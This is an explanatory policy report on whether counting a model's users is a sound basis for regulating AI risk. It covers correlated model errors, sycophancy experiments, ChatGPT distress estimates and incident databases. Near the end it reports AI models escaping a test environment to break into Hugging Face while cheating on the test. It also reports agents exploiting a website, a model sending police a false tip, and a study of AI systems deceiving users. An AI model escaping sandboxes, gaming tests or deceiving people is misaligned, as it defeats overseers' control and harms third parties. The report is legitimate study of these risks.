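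Political bias may come close to meeting that condition. *IssueBench* (2025) combined 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates for writing requests, giving about 2.5 million prompts. Eight leading models from four families had very similar biases on the vast majority of the issues.

This similarity makes it more reasonable to rank models by users, but it weakens the case for a threshold that applies to each model separately. If ten models share a bias and each has 10 million users, their total effect is the same as that of one model with the same bias and 100 million users, but a threshold of 50 million users would cover only the large model. If the ten models had different biases, their effects would partly cancel out, so one dominant model would be worse.

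Small effects on individuals can also have a disproportionate result when a society decides by majority. Imagine an election in which 40 million people vote, half of them use the same model, and the model switches a net 1 in 200 of its users from one candidate to the other. That moves 100,000 votes and changes the gap between the candidates by 200,000, or half a percentage point. This would be enough to decide a very close election, but would usually not change who wins. Hacker and colleagues distinguish the sum of many individual harms from a collective harm, such as the failure of an institution, that exceeds this sum. Swinging an election would be a collective harm even if the model barely influenced most voters.

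### Harm that hits everyone at once

Wide use could also create systemic risk because a single failure affects everyone who depends on the same model. The failure might be a security flaw, a long outage or an update that makes the model give dangerous advice.

Suppose ten models have 10 million users each and another model has 100 million. Each model has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, a failure affects all of that model's users, and the ten models fail independently.

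| | Ten models | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of users affected per year | 1 million | 1 million |
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that at least 50 million users are affected | About 2 in 100 million | 1% |

At least five of the ten models have to fail in the same year for failures to affect 50 million users. There are 252 ways to choose five models out of ten, and the chance that any particular five all fail is 0.01^5, or 1 in 10 billion. Multiplying these gives about 2.5 in 100 million, close to the exact figure of 2.4 in 100 million. Spreading users over ten models makes small failures more common but very large ones extremely rare.

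Whether the single model is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of people affected. If harm is proportional to that number, the two arrangements are equally bad on average. The single model is worse if a failure affecting 100 million people does more than ten times the damage of one affecting 10 million, for instance because people have no working alternative to switch to. If harm grew with the square of the number affected, the single model's expected harm would be about nine times that of the other arrangement.

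Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farm grows the same crop. They prove that a shared algorithm can do damage even without a common failure of this kind. In their model, two firms take turns hiring from the same pool of candidates, and each can use either its own evaluators or a more accurate shared algorithm. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would make better hires on average if neither used it. This is because the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice when both use it, whereas its own evaluators would give a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates.

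### When models fail together

The figure of 2 in 100 million assumes that the ten models fail independently. If a tenth of each model's 1% risk instead comes from a common cause that makes all ten fail together, such as an error in shared training data, the chance that at least 50 million users are affected rises to about 1 in 1,000. That is roughly 40,000 times higher, although no model has gained users or become less reliable.

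Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. In a second dataset with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

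These studies measure whether wrong models give the same wrong answer, which is slightly different from whether models fail on the same cases. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure whether several systems fail the same people:

ratio = share of people failed by every system ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, all three should fail the same 0.1% of people. If they actually all fail the same 1%, the ratio of actual to expected shared failures is 10. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, because the method of adaptation mattered a lot. A hundred products built on one popular model therefore won't necessarily fail the same people.

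Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked them at random. Some of that difference is probably legitimate, since firms should often agree about who is unqualified.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less of a problem than critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm, and that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many. They also say a regulator or company could, in theory, combine many algorithms into one that performs at least as well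 as the separate ones, but they doubt this is practical.

The argument about jobs does not apply to most chatbot failures, because the number of people who receive bad medical advice is not fixed. Combining models well is also hard. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

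Hacker and colleagues treat the failure of one widely used model and the correlated failure of several models as separate sources of systemic risk. A threshold based on the users of one model addresses only the first. To assess the second, a regulator would need to know which models share training data or other components, as well as how many people use each one.

### How to count users

Röttger and colleagues count only people who interact with a model directly, for example by typing a question into a chatbot. They leave out people who read an AI-written article or receive an automated decision, because otherwise almost every internet user would count as a user of every major model.

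This is a sensible definition for studying how chatbots influence beliefs, but it leaves out many potential victims of a shared failure. In the hiring simulation, for example, firms use the models, but the people harmed are applicants who may never have used them. Röttger and colleagues also exclude the risks of using models in critical areas such as healthcare and finance, where a failure could do great damage even if few people used the model directly.

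The right way to count users depends on how they get access. Some use a website or app, while others use an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model. Röttger and colleagues propose counting everyone who sends more than N requests to a particular model within a set period, such as a month.

| Type of access | What the provider counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
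| Website or app with registration | User accounts | Heavy and occasional users count the same |
| Website or app without registration | Internet (IP) addresses | One person may have several addresses, and several people may share one |
| API | Customer accounts | One account may run an app with many users |

They suggest setting N above one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. But their theory of harm depends on repeated exposure, and under this method someone who asks three questions a month counts the same as someone who talks to the model for hours every day.

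A developer's user count can be far too low when people use its model through an API. If another company builds a popular app on the model, the developer may see only one customer. Röttger and colleagues would therefore require the company that runs the app to report its users, and the regulator would add up the reports for each model.

Adding up reports can count the same person several times. If the same 4 million people use a model through a chatbot, a search engine and an office program run by three companies, the total comes to 12 million. Double counting seems likely to matter for models that companies build into many everyday products, although Röttger and colleagues expect its effect to be negligible. Companies could remove the duplicates only by comparing their users' identities, which raises privacy problems. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and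 counting of active recipients* (2023), written for the Digital Services Act, tells companies to avoid double counting where possible but does not allow them to track people to do so.

Outsiders cannot easily produce better numbers. Röttger and colleagues reject download counts and online mentions because these measure popularity rather than use. They also reject surveys, because most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

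### What existing counts show

A case under the Digital Services Act shows how much the method of counting users can matter. The online shop Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the part with other sellers is a platform under that law. Zalando claimed about 30 million monthly users for that part, based on its share of sales, which was below the threshold of 45 million. The Commission counted all 83 million of the site's users because Zalando could not tell which of them had seen other sellers' products. The EU's General Court accepted the Commission's count, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). A company that uses an AI model for only some of its answers could have the same difficulty telling which users to count.

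Companies that protect their users' privacy may not be able to count them accurately. DuckDuckGo does not track people and estimates its user numbers from surveys and anonymized data, according to its *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* page. For June 2026, it estimated that Duck.ai, its service for using other companies' chatbots anonymously, had 0.6 million monthly users in the EU, with a margin of error of plus or minus 618,000, which is larger than the estimate.

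User numbers can also change quickly. ChatGPT's search feature had 11.2 million monthly users in the EU as of October 2024 and an average of 41.3 million over the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives an average of 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, almost 17 times the first figure.

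The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced that ChatGPT became subject to the Act's strictest rules on 31 August 2026 and had until January 2027 to comply. At the designation, OpenAI was reporting 159.1 million search users, about three and a half times the threshold. A developer can work out a model's training compute in advance, but a user threshold takes effect only after people have started using the model, and sometimes long after.

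Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that even 159.1 million is only part of ChatGPT's EU audience, because the chatbot doesn't always search the web. The figures also don't show how many people used any one of the models behind the search feature, which is the number a threshold under the AI Act would need.

In a 2023 post for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, Rishi Bommasani preferred thresholds based on a model's impact to thresholds based on compute, but noted that most people use these models through other companies' applications. The post therefore proposed that providers of high-risk AI systems, which must register in an EU database, also declare which models their systems depend on. Counting the high-risk systems built on a model would be a better guide to shared failures than counting its chatbot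 users, but a poor guide to gradual changes in public opinion.

### Two thresholds without the data to set them

Röttger and colleagues propose a reporting threshold and a trigger threshold. Any organization that gives people access to general-purpose models, including models made by others, would have to report each model's number of users every month if it had enough users across all its models. They expect a sensible reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of organizations. The trigger threshold, which they would probably set in the millions, applies to a model's total number of users across all these organizations.

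The reporting threshold could leave some use of open-weight models uncounted, since many small organizations can offer the same model. If the threshold were 5,000 users and 2,000 organizations each served 4,000 people with the same model, none of its 8 million users would be counted. Röttger and colleagues expect most people to use a few large providers, in which case the undercount would usually be small.

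They suggest starting the reporting several months before setting the thresholds, because nobody yet knows how many organizations offer these models or how many people use each one. They do not address whether the AI Act allows regulators to demand these reports.

The reports would help a regulator decide how many organizations and models to cover. Röttger and colleagues suggest, for example, setting the reporting threshold to capture 90% of users or the 100 largest providers. But the reports would not establish that the trigger threshold predicts risk. To justify treating a model with 5 million users differently from one with 500,000, a regulator would also need to know how much harm each model does.

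Counting each version of a model separately also creates a problem when a company replaces the model behind its chatbot. The new version starts with no users, even if it has the same biases and takes over the old version's entire audience within days. The regulator would have to classify it again after the next monthly report.

### A dangerous model with few users

A threshold of millions of users would miss Claude Mythos Preview, since Anthropic restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. If other developers are as cautious, the most dangerous models may have some of the lowest user counts. This rules out using reach alone, but it is compatible with the proposal by Röttger and colleagues to use reach as one criterion alongside compute and tests of ability.

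The risk of deliberate misuse rises with the number of users, since each additional user might want to cause harm. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 users would attempt a serious attack if a model made it possible. The chance that at least one user tries is about 10% with 10,000 users, 63% with 100,000, and more than 99.9% with 1 million. Under this assumption, nearly all of the increase happens before the model reaches millions of users, so a threshold designed for gradual changes in public opinion would be much too high for misuse.

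Röttger and colleagues also leave out people who run a model privately on their own computers. This makes sense for measuring bias, because they probably add little to a count in the millions. But the count would also exclude an attacker who downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and runs it at home.

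## What has been measured about harm and number of users

User thresholds rest mainly on arguments about how small harms add up. Evidence from real users could test those arguments. OpenAI has published some of the most detailed evidence in its estimates of how many people show signs of distress while using ChatGPT.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly users whose conversations contain signs of three mental-health problems. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's chief executive, as cited by Raicu, an internet-ethics specialist at Santa Clara University. By autumn 2026 it had 1.2 billion, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The table converts the shares into numbers of people.

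| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users and the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

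The last column is a projection, since the shares date from October 2025 and may have changed. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still applied the old share to a newer total of 900 million users, which gave 1.35 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent. Adding up the rows would double-count users who show more than one sign.

OpenAI's method of finding these users also produces false positives, which the company says it has to accept to find a useful share of the real cases. These errors matter more when real cases are rare. Suppose that 400,000 of the 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system detects 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag 320,000 real cases and about 240,000 false ones, for the total of 560,000 in the table. These error rates are invented, but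 they show that more than four in ten flagged users could be false positives even if the system were right about 99.97% of the users without signs.

Even perfect detection would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because people who are already unwell may turn to a chatbot for help. NPR cites a survey in which 3 in 10 adults said they used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. It also describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months while hiding the depth of her suffering from her family and therapist. Her conversations are evidence of her distress, but not of how she would have fared without the chatbot. Researchers could estimate ChatGPT's effect only by comparing its users with similar people who did not use it.

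Reports of deaths have the same problem. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarizes a Wall Street Journal article from October 2026 that linked at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations the year before. Digital Trends notes that these links alone do not show that the chatbot caused any of the incidents.

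OpenAI's figures also cover only one service at one size, so they don't show whether the rate of distress changes with the number of users. If the rate is constant, the number of people affected rises in proportion to the number of users, with no jump at 45 million.

The risk to each user can also change a lot while the number of users stays the same. OpenAI estimates that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut by 65% the rate of responses that broke its guidelines on suicide and self-harm. The number of users would have to almost triple to offset this. OpenAI wrote the guidelines and made the estimate itself, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another about responses only 71–77% of the time. But if the estimate is roughly right, a regulator who watched only the user count would have missed a large change in risk.

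### A fault that reached everyone at once

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it had recognized the problem and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

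Several changes in training probably combined to cause the fault. OpenAI had begun to reward the model for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update got good results in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

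ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Fewer people would have encountered the fault, because some users probably did not use GPT-4o during those few days. The episode is still an example of the same fault reaching many users, which is why wide use is worrying. It is weaker evidence of harm, because OpenAI did not report how many people acted on the model's bad advice or what happened to them.

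Neither a compute threshold nor a user threshold could have distinguished the faulty version from the one it replaced, because an update of this kind adds little to a model's training compute and both versions served the same users. The EU's threshold of 45 million users would not have covered ChatGPT on the figures then available, since The Decoder reported 41.3 million monthly EU users for its search feature.

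Wide use may also have shortened the episode. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback after the release, and it says real-world use helps it spot subtle problems that its tests miss. Suppose a fault lasts 4 days in a chatbot with 500 million users but goes unnoticed for 40 days in one with 5 million. The larger chatbot exposes 100 times as many people for a tenth as long, so total exposure is only ten times as high.

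### Experiments with biased chatbots

Randomized experiments can show whether a chatbot causes a change, because chance decides which participants use which version. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized experiment with 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Nobody told the participants their chatbot might be biased.

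In one task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget among four services. They proposed a division, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, among people whose chatbot leaned the opposite way from their party.

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
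| Democrats with a conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with a liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All of these changes were in the direction of the chatbot's bias, though the last is small enough that it could be due to chance. In another task, participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. The biased chatbots often shifted opinions in this task too, but the liberal one had no more effect than the neutral one on topics that liberals usually support. The neutral chatbot also moved people in a liberal direction on those topics, so a developer that intends no bias may still influence its users. People who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who did not.

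Writing assistants can have a similar effect without any conversation. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that favoured one side, and their answers in a later survey shifted towards that side.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two further experiments, with 2,582 people in total, that found the same for biased autocomplete, which suggests the next words as a person types. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale and reports that warning people about the bias made little difference.

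These experiments are good evidence that a biased model can change what people think and decide. But the researchers made the models biased on purpose, usually more strongly than one would expect of a commercial product, and measured the effect soon after use. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured persuasion a month later, though, and found that a little over a third of the effect remained.

### Why the comparison matters

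In experiments on flattery, the same chatbot can look harmful or helpful depending on what researchers compare it with. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a non-flattering one. They adjusted the flattering chatbot to endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

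People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were in the conflict, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. But they trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, so competition for users may not remove the flattery. A similar experiment in which 804 people considered invented conflicts found larger effects. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions, not whether they later apologized.

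Neither experiment had a group that used no AI, so they cannot show whether a flattering chatbot is worse than no chatbot. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included such a group. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without AI, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some talked to one instructed to flatter more.

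The ordinary chatbot flattered people, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how much choices vary from person to person). More flattery weakened this effect, but even the extra-flattering chatbot did not leave people significantly further apart than using no chatbot.

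Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the chatbot's answers outweighed the flattery, and participants were indeed more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% expected the opposite, that the chatbot would push people further in the direction they already leaned.

The two studies are compatible, because a flattering chatbot can be worse than a balanced one and still be better than nothing for many decisions. A regulator who multiplies the harm found by Cheng and colleagues by the number of people who use flattering chatbots would be assuming that those people would otherwise have used a balanced chatbot. Some of them would have asked a friend instead, who might also have taken their side.

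Averages from such experiments also reveal little about rare but severe harm. If 0.15% of participants were at risk of suicide, a sample of 1,500 would include about two such people. A chatbot could be very dangerous for those two and still improve participants' decisions on average.

### From the laboratory to a population

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* suggests that a biased model used by many people could sway a whole population's position on a policy. The experiments make this plausible, but extrapolating from the laboratory to a population requires several further assumptions. The table applies three of them to the half-point shift from the autocomplete study, which is 12.5 points on a 100-point scale. The multipliers are illustrative, though the last is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

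| Assumption | Multiplier | Average shift among all users |
|---|---|---|
| Every user has the same experience as in the laboratory | – | 12.5 points |
| Only 5% of users write about the issue with the model's help | 0.05 | 0.625 points |
| The real product's bias has a fifth of the effect | 0.2 | 0.125 points |
| 40% of the effect remains after a month | 0.4 | 0.05 points |

The final figure is 250 times smaller than the first. It could be too low, because people use chatbots repeatedly and small effects might build up over years or spread when users talk to other people. But repeated exposure might add nothing after the first few times, and news or friends might push people the other way. These experiments were too short to tell which is more likely.

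In this calculation, the average user's opinion moves by 0.05 points whether the model has 5 million users or 50 million. Popularity changes only the effect on the population as a whole. If a tenth of the population uses the model and nobody else is affected, the population's average opinion moves by 0.005 points, and if four-tenths use it, by 0.02 points. The effect rises in proportion to the share of people who use the model, so these experiments support taking popularity into account, but not any particular threshold.

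### Where the 45 million figure comes from

EU lawmakers set the Digital Services Act's 45 million user threshold at about a tenth of the EU's roughly 450 million people. They adopted it shortly before ChatGPT existed, so it was not based on evidence about chatbots. According to the Act's preamble, once a service reaches a significant share of the population, its risks may have a disproportionate impact. National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* offers a similar rationale, that scale gives a service more power to shape public debate and influence behaviour.

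This is a reasonable argument for paying more attention to large services, but it does not justify setting the line at a tenth of the EU's population rather than a twentieth or a fifth. The preamble does not cite any measurement of harm at that level. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the figure if the population changes by at least 5%, so that it remains about a tenth, but has no comparable rule for when evidence about harm changes.

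An EU-wide user count can also hide a service's importance in a single country. A service with 40 million users, all in Germany, would fall below the threshold even though almost half the country used it. One with 46 million users spread evenly across the EU would exceed the threshold while reaching only about a tenth of each country's population. The German service is probably the greater concern for influence over a national election.

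Enforcement has not yet supplied the missing evidence. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, fines under the Act have reached €870 million, including €550 million for the shopping site AliExpress in July 2026. These fines are evidence that some large services broke the rules, but they do not show that large services are more dangerous than small ones, because small services do not have the same duties.

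The gaming platform Roblox reported 46.6 million monthly EU users, just above the threshold of 45 million, and came under the strictest rules on the same day as ChatGPT. If a small drop in users kept it below the threshold for a year, the Commission could remove it from the group of services those rules cover, even if it had become no safer for the children who use it.

### Size thresholds in the UK

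The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 places the most duties on a class of social platforms called Category 1. Before setting thresholds for this class, ministers must consider how a service's number of users and its features affect how easily, quickly and widely content spreads. In 2024 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, recommended two ways for a service to enter the class, and the government adopted them in 2025.

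| UK users | Features the service must also have |
|---|---|
| More than 34 million, about half the population | A recommender system, which chooses the content each user sees |
| More than 7 million, about a tenth of the population | A recommender system and a way for users to forward or share content |

Ofcom's approach improves on a simple user count because content can spread very differently on two services of the same size. However, spread is only one step towards harm, since harmless jokes also spread widely. The approach is also hard to transfer to AI models, because a chatbot usually gives each answer to one person, whereas a post on a social network can reach millions through sharing.

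The lower UK threshold and the EU threshold are each about a tenth of the population, which is 7 million people in the UK and 45 million in the EU. They make more sense as judgments about when a service has become important to a particular society than as estimates of how many people must be exposed before harm becomes serious. If harm became serious at a fixed number of people, the two thresholds could not both be right.

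The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, went to court because it feared that the lower threshold would place Wikipedia in Category 1. It argued that the rules were too broad and that the duty to offer identity checks would threaten the privacy and safety of its volunteer editors. The High Court dismissed the case in August 2025, but warned that its decision did not permit Ofcom and the government to seriously impede Wikipedia's work. If Wikipedia is as low-risk as the foundation believes, placing it in Category 1 would be a false positive.

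Charities and some members of parliament had the opposite complaint, that the thresholds would miss small but very harmful services. Their best-known example was a suicide forum that the BBC had linked to at least 50 deaths in the UK. The law allowed ministers to put such a service in Category 1 based on its features alone, but they kept the user thresholds. Ofcom set up a team to deal with small but risky services, and in April 2025 it began investigating the forum under duties that apply to services of any size.

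Defenders of size thresholds can reply that a large service exposes far more people. If a forum with 50,000 users seriously harms 1 in 1,000 of them, and a platform with 50 million users seriously harms 1 in a million, each harms 50 people. At a slightly higher rate, the platform would do more harm in total, despite being almost 1,000 times safer for each user.

This reply works only if risk per user varies less than the number of users. That may be true for mild harms on similar services. But a forum where people encourage one another to die could easily be more than 1,000 times as dangerous per user as a general social network, and a threshold of tens of millions of users would then miss the more harmful service.

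### ChatGPT's status in the EU

ChatGPT is the first chatbot subject to the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, which apply to it as a very large online search engine. The Commission's decision to apply them was not a finding of wrongdoing, as Search Engine Journal points out.

OpenAI's latest count is 185.6 million monthly EU users of the search feature, which is four times the threshold and about 41% of the EU's population. OpenAI had already reported 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025, a period that ended more than a year before the stricter duties start in January 2027.

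From then on, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, children and users' mental well-being, and pay for a yearly outside audit. It is less clear how far these duties extend to conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the Commission's decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a system related to search. This matters because emotional dependence and flattery can also arise in conversations without a web search.

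The new status may also produce better evidence, because approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks. If OpenAI has kept suitable records, researchers could apply a single detection method to past conversations and check whether the share of users in distress changed as ChatGPT's audience grew. They would still have to separate the effect of growth from the effects of new models and changes in who uses the service.

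## What incident records show about compute and users

The most direct test of either threshold is whether models above it have caused more serious harm than models below it. Public databases list thousands of AI incidents but not the training compute or user count of the models involved, so they provide only indirect evidence. A search of research preprints found no study that adds these figures to the incident records and compares models, though one may exist elsewhere.

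### What the records contain

Researchers rely mainly on two public databases. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near harm from volunteers, mostly news articles, and its editors group them into incidents. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses language models to find and sort news stories. The AI Act creates a third record by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

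| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AI Act reports on models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Harm and near harm | Harm, and hazards that could plausibly lead to harm | Serious incidents, such as deaths or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Where reports come from | Volunteers and editors | Automated analysis of news | Providers |
| Does it identify the model? | Often only a product or a type of system | It has no field for the model | It should, since providers report on their own models |
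| Size | Entries numbered up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 | About 19,565 entries on 3 December 2026 | No public count |

The OECD monitor had about 17,629 entries in mid-September, so it gained roughly 1,900 in eleven weeks. Many of these entries are not separate harmful events. One from 2 December 2026 records a warning by Elon Musk that AI could wipe out humanity. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 entries for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general commentary.

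The AI Incident Database is more selective, but its contents depend on what its editors look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added from May to July 2026. They include a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton searched for older cases there. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

Many titles in the list refer only to a deepfake or something AI-generated. Others name a product such as ChatGPT, which can run on several models. The AI Incident Database lists Amazon's experimental hiring tool under the general label *Enterprise AI systems*. In an entry from November 2026, AI agents tried to exploit flaws in Epoch AI's website during another company's safety test. Epoch AI did not name the models because it had not verified which were involved.

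Reports under the AI Act should be more precise. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). However, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened, so a model that escaped from a test without doing damage might never appear in the record.

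Providers of high-risk AI systems will separately have to report to national authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The EU has postponed the rules for these systems until at least December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act does not require officials to combine or publish either set of reports. Even an official who could read every report could not use them to test the compute threshold, since providers of most models below it have no duty to report under Article 55.

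### Incidents by company and over time

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares companies, which is the closest thing to a comparison of models. It merged three databases, removed duplicates and linked the remaining 9,001 incidents to the companies that provided or used the AI. Alphabet had the most incidents of any company registered with the US securities regulator. OpenAI, which is not registered, had more than any registered company except Alphabet.

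Company incident totals are limited evidence for either threshold because they mix very different systems. The high totals for Alphabet and OpenAI seem to support both thresholds, since both companies train very large models and have huge audiences. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Both count as Alphabet incidents, though only the Gemini case clearly involved a general-purpose model. Tesla also ranks high, and its incidents include crashes with driver-assistance features.

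Trends over time are equally hard to interpret. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index figures of 149 incidents in 2023 and 362 in 2025. Frontier training compute and the number of users both grew over those years, so the increase is consistent with either threshold predicting risk. Recorded incidents may also have risen simply because people used AI more and journalists paid more attention to it.

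*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of incidents with an index of AI use and finds that use is rising substantially faster. The incident index is crude because it combines actual harm, misuse that companies blocked, and lawsuits.

Mengesha and colleagues reached a similar result for one harm. They estimate that Americans sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from 60% to about a third. They applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and they give only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell.

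If more training compute made chatbots more dangerous per conversation, one might have expected that share to rise. But developers were also improving safeguards, which could have hidden such an effect.

Misbehaviour by AI agents may be following a different trend. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations and agent sessions posted on X. They found 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026 in which an AI system appeared to deceive people or act against their wishes. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest probably does not explain the whole increase. Growing use of agents might, but nobody knows how many agent sessions took place.

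### Four cases from 2026

Individual cases can show whether a model's size plausibly contributed to harm, but not how often harm occurs. Little public information is available about the best-known cases of 2026.

| Case | Training compute | Number of users | Did size plausibly matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaks into Hugging Face | Undisclosed, very probably above 10^25 FLOP | Irrelevant, since it happened in a test | Compute probably did |
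| 19 cases published by OpenAI | Undisclosed | Not available for each case | Unclear |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | Undisclosed | Irrelevant, since the public was not using it | Probably not |
| Grok makes sexualised images | Not public for the image tool | Not public for the image tool | Reach probably did, compute probably did not |

In July, two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and were trying to cheat on the test. A user threshold would not have helped, but this case supports a compute threshold better than the other cases do, since a much weaker model probably could not have carried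 out the attack.

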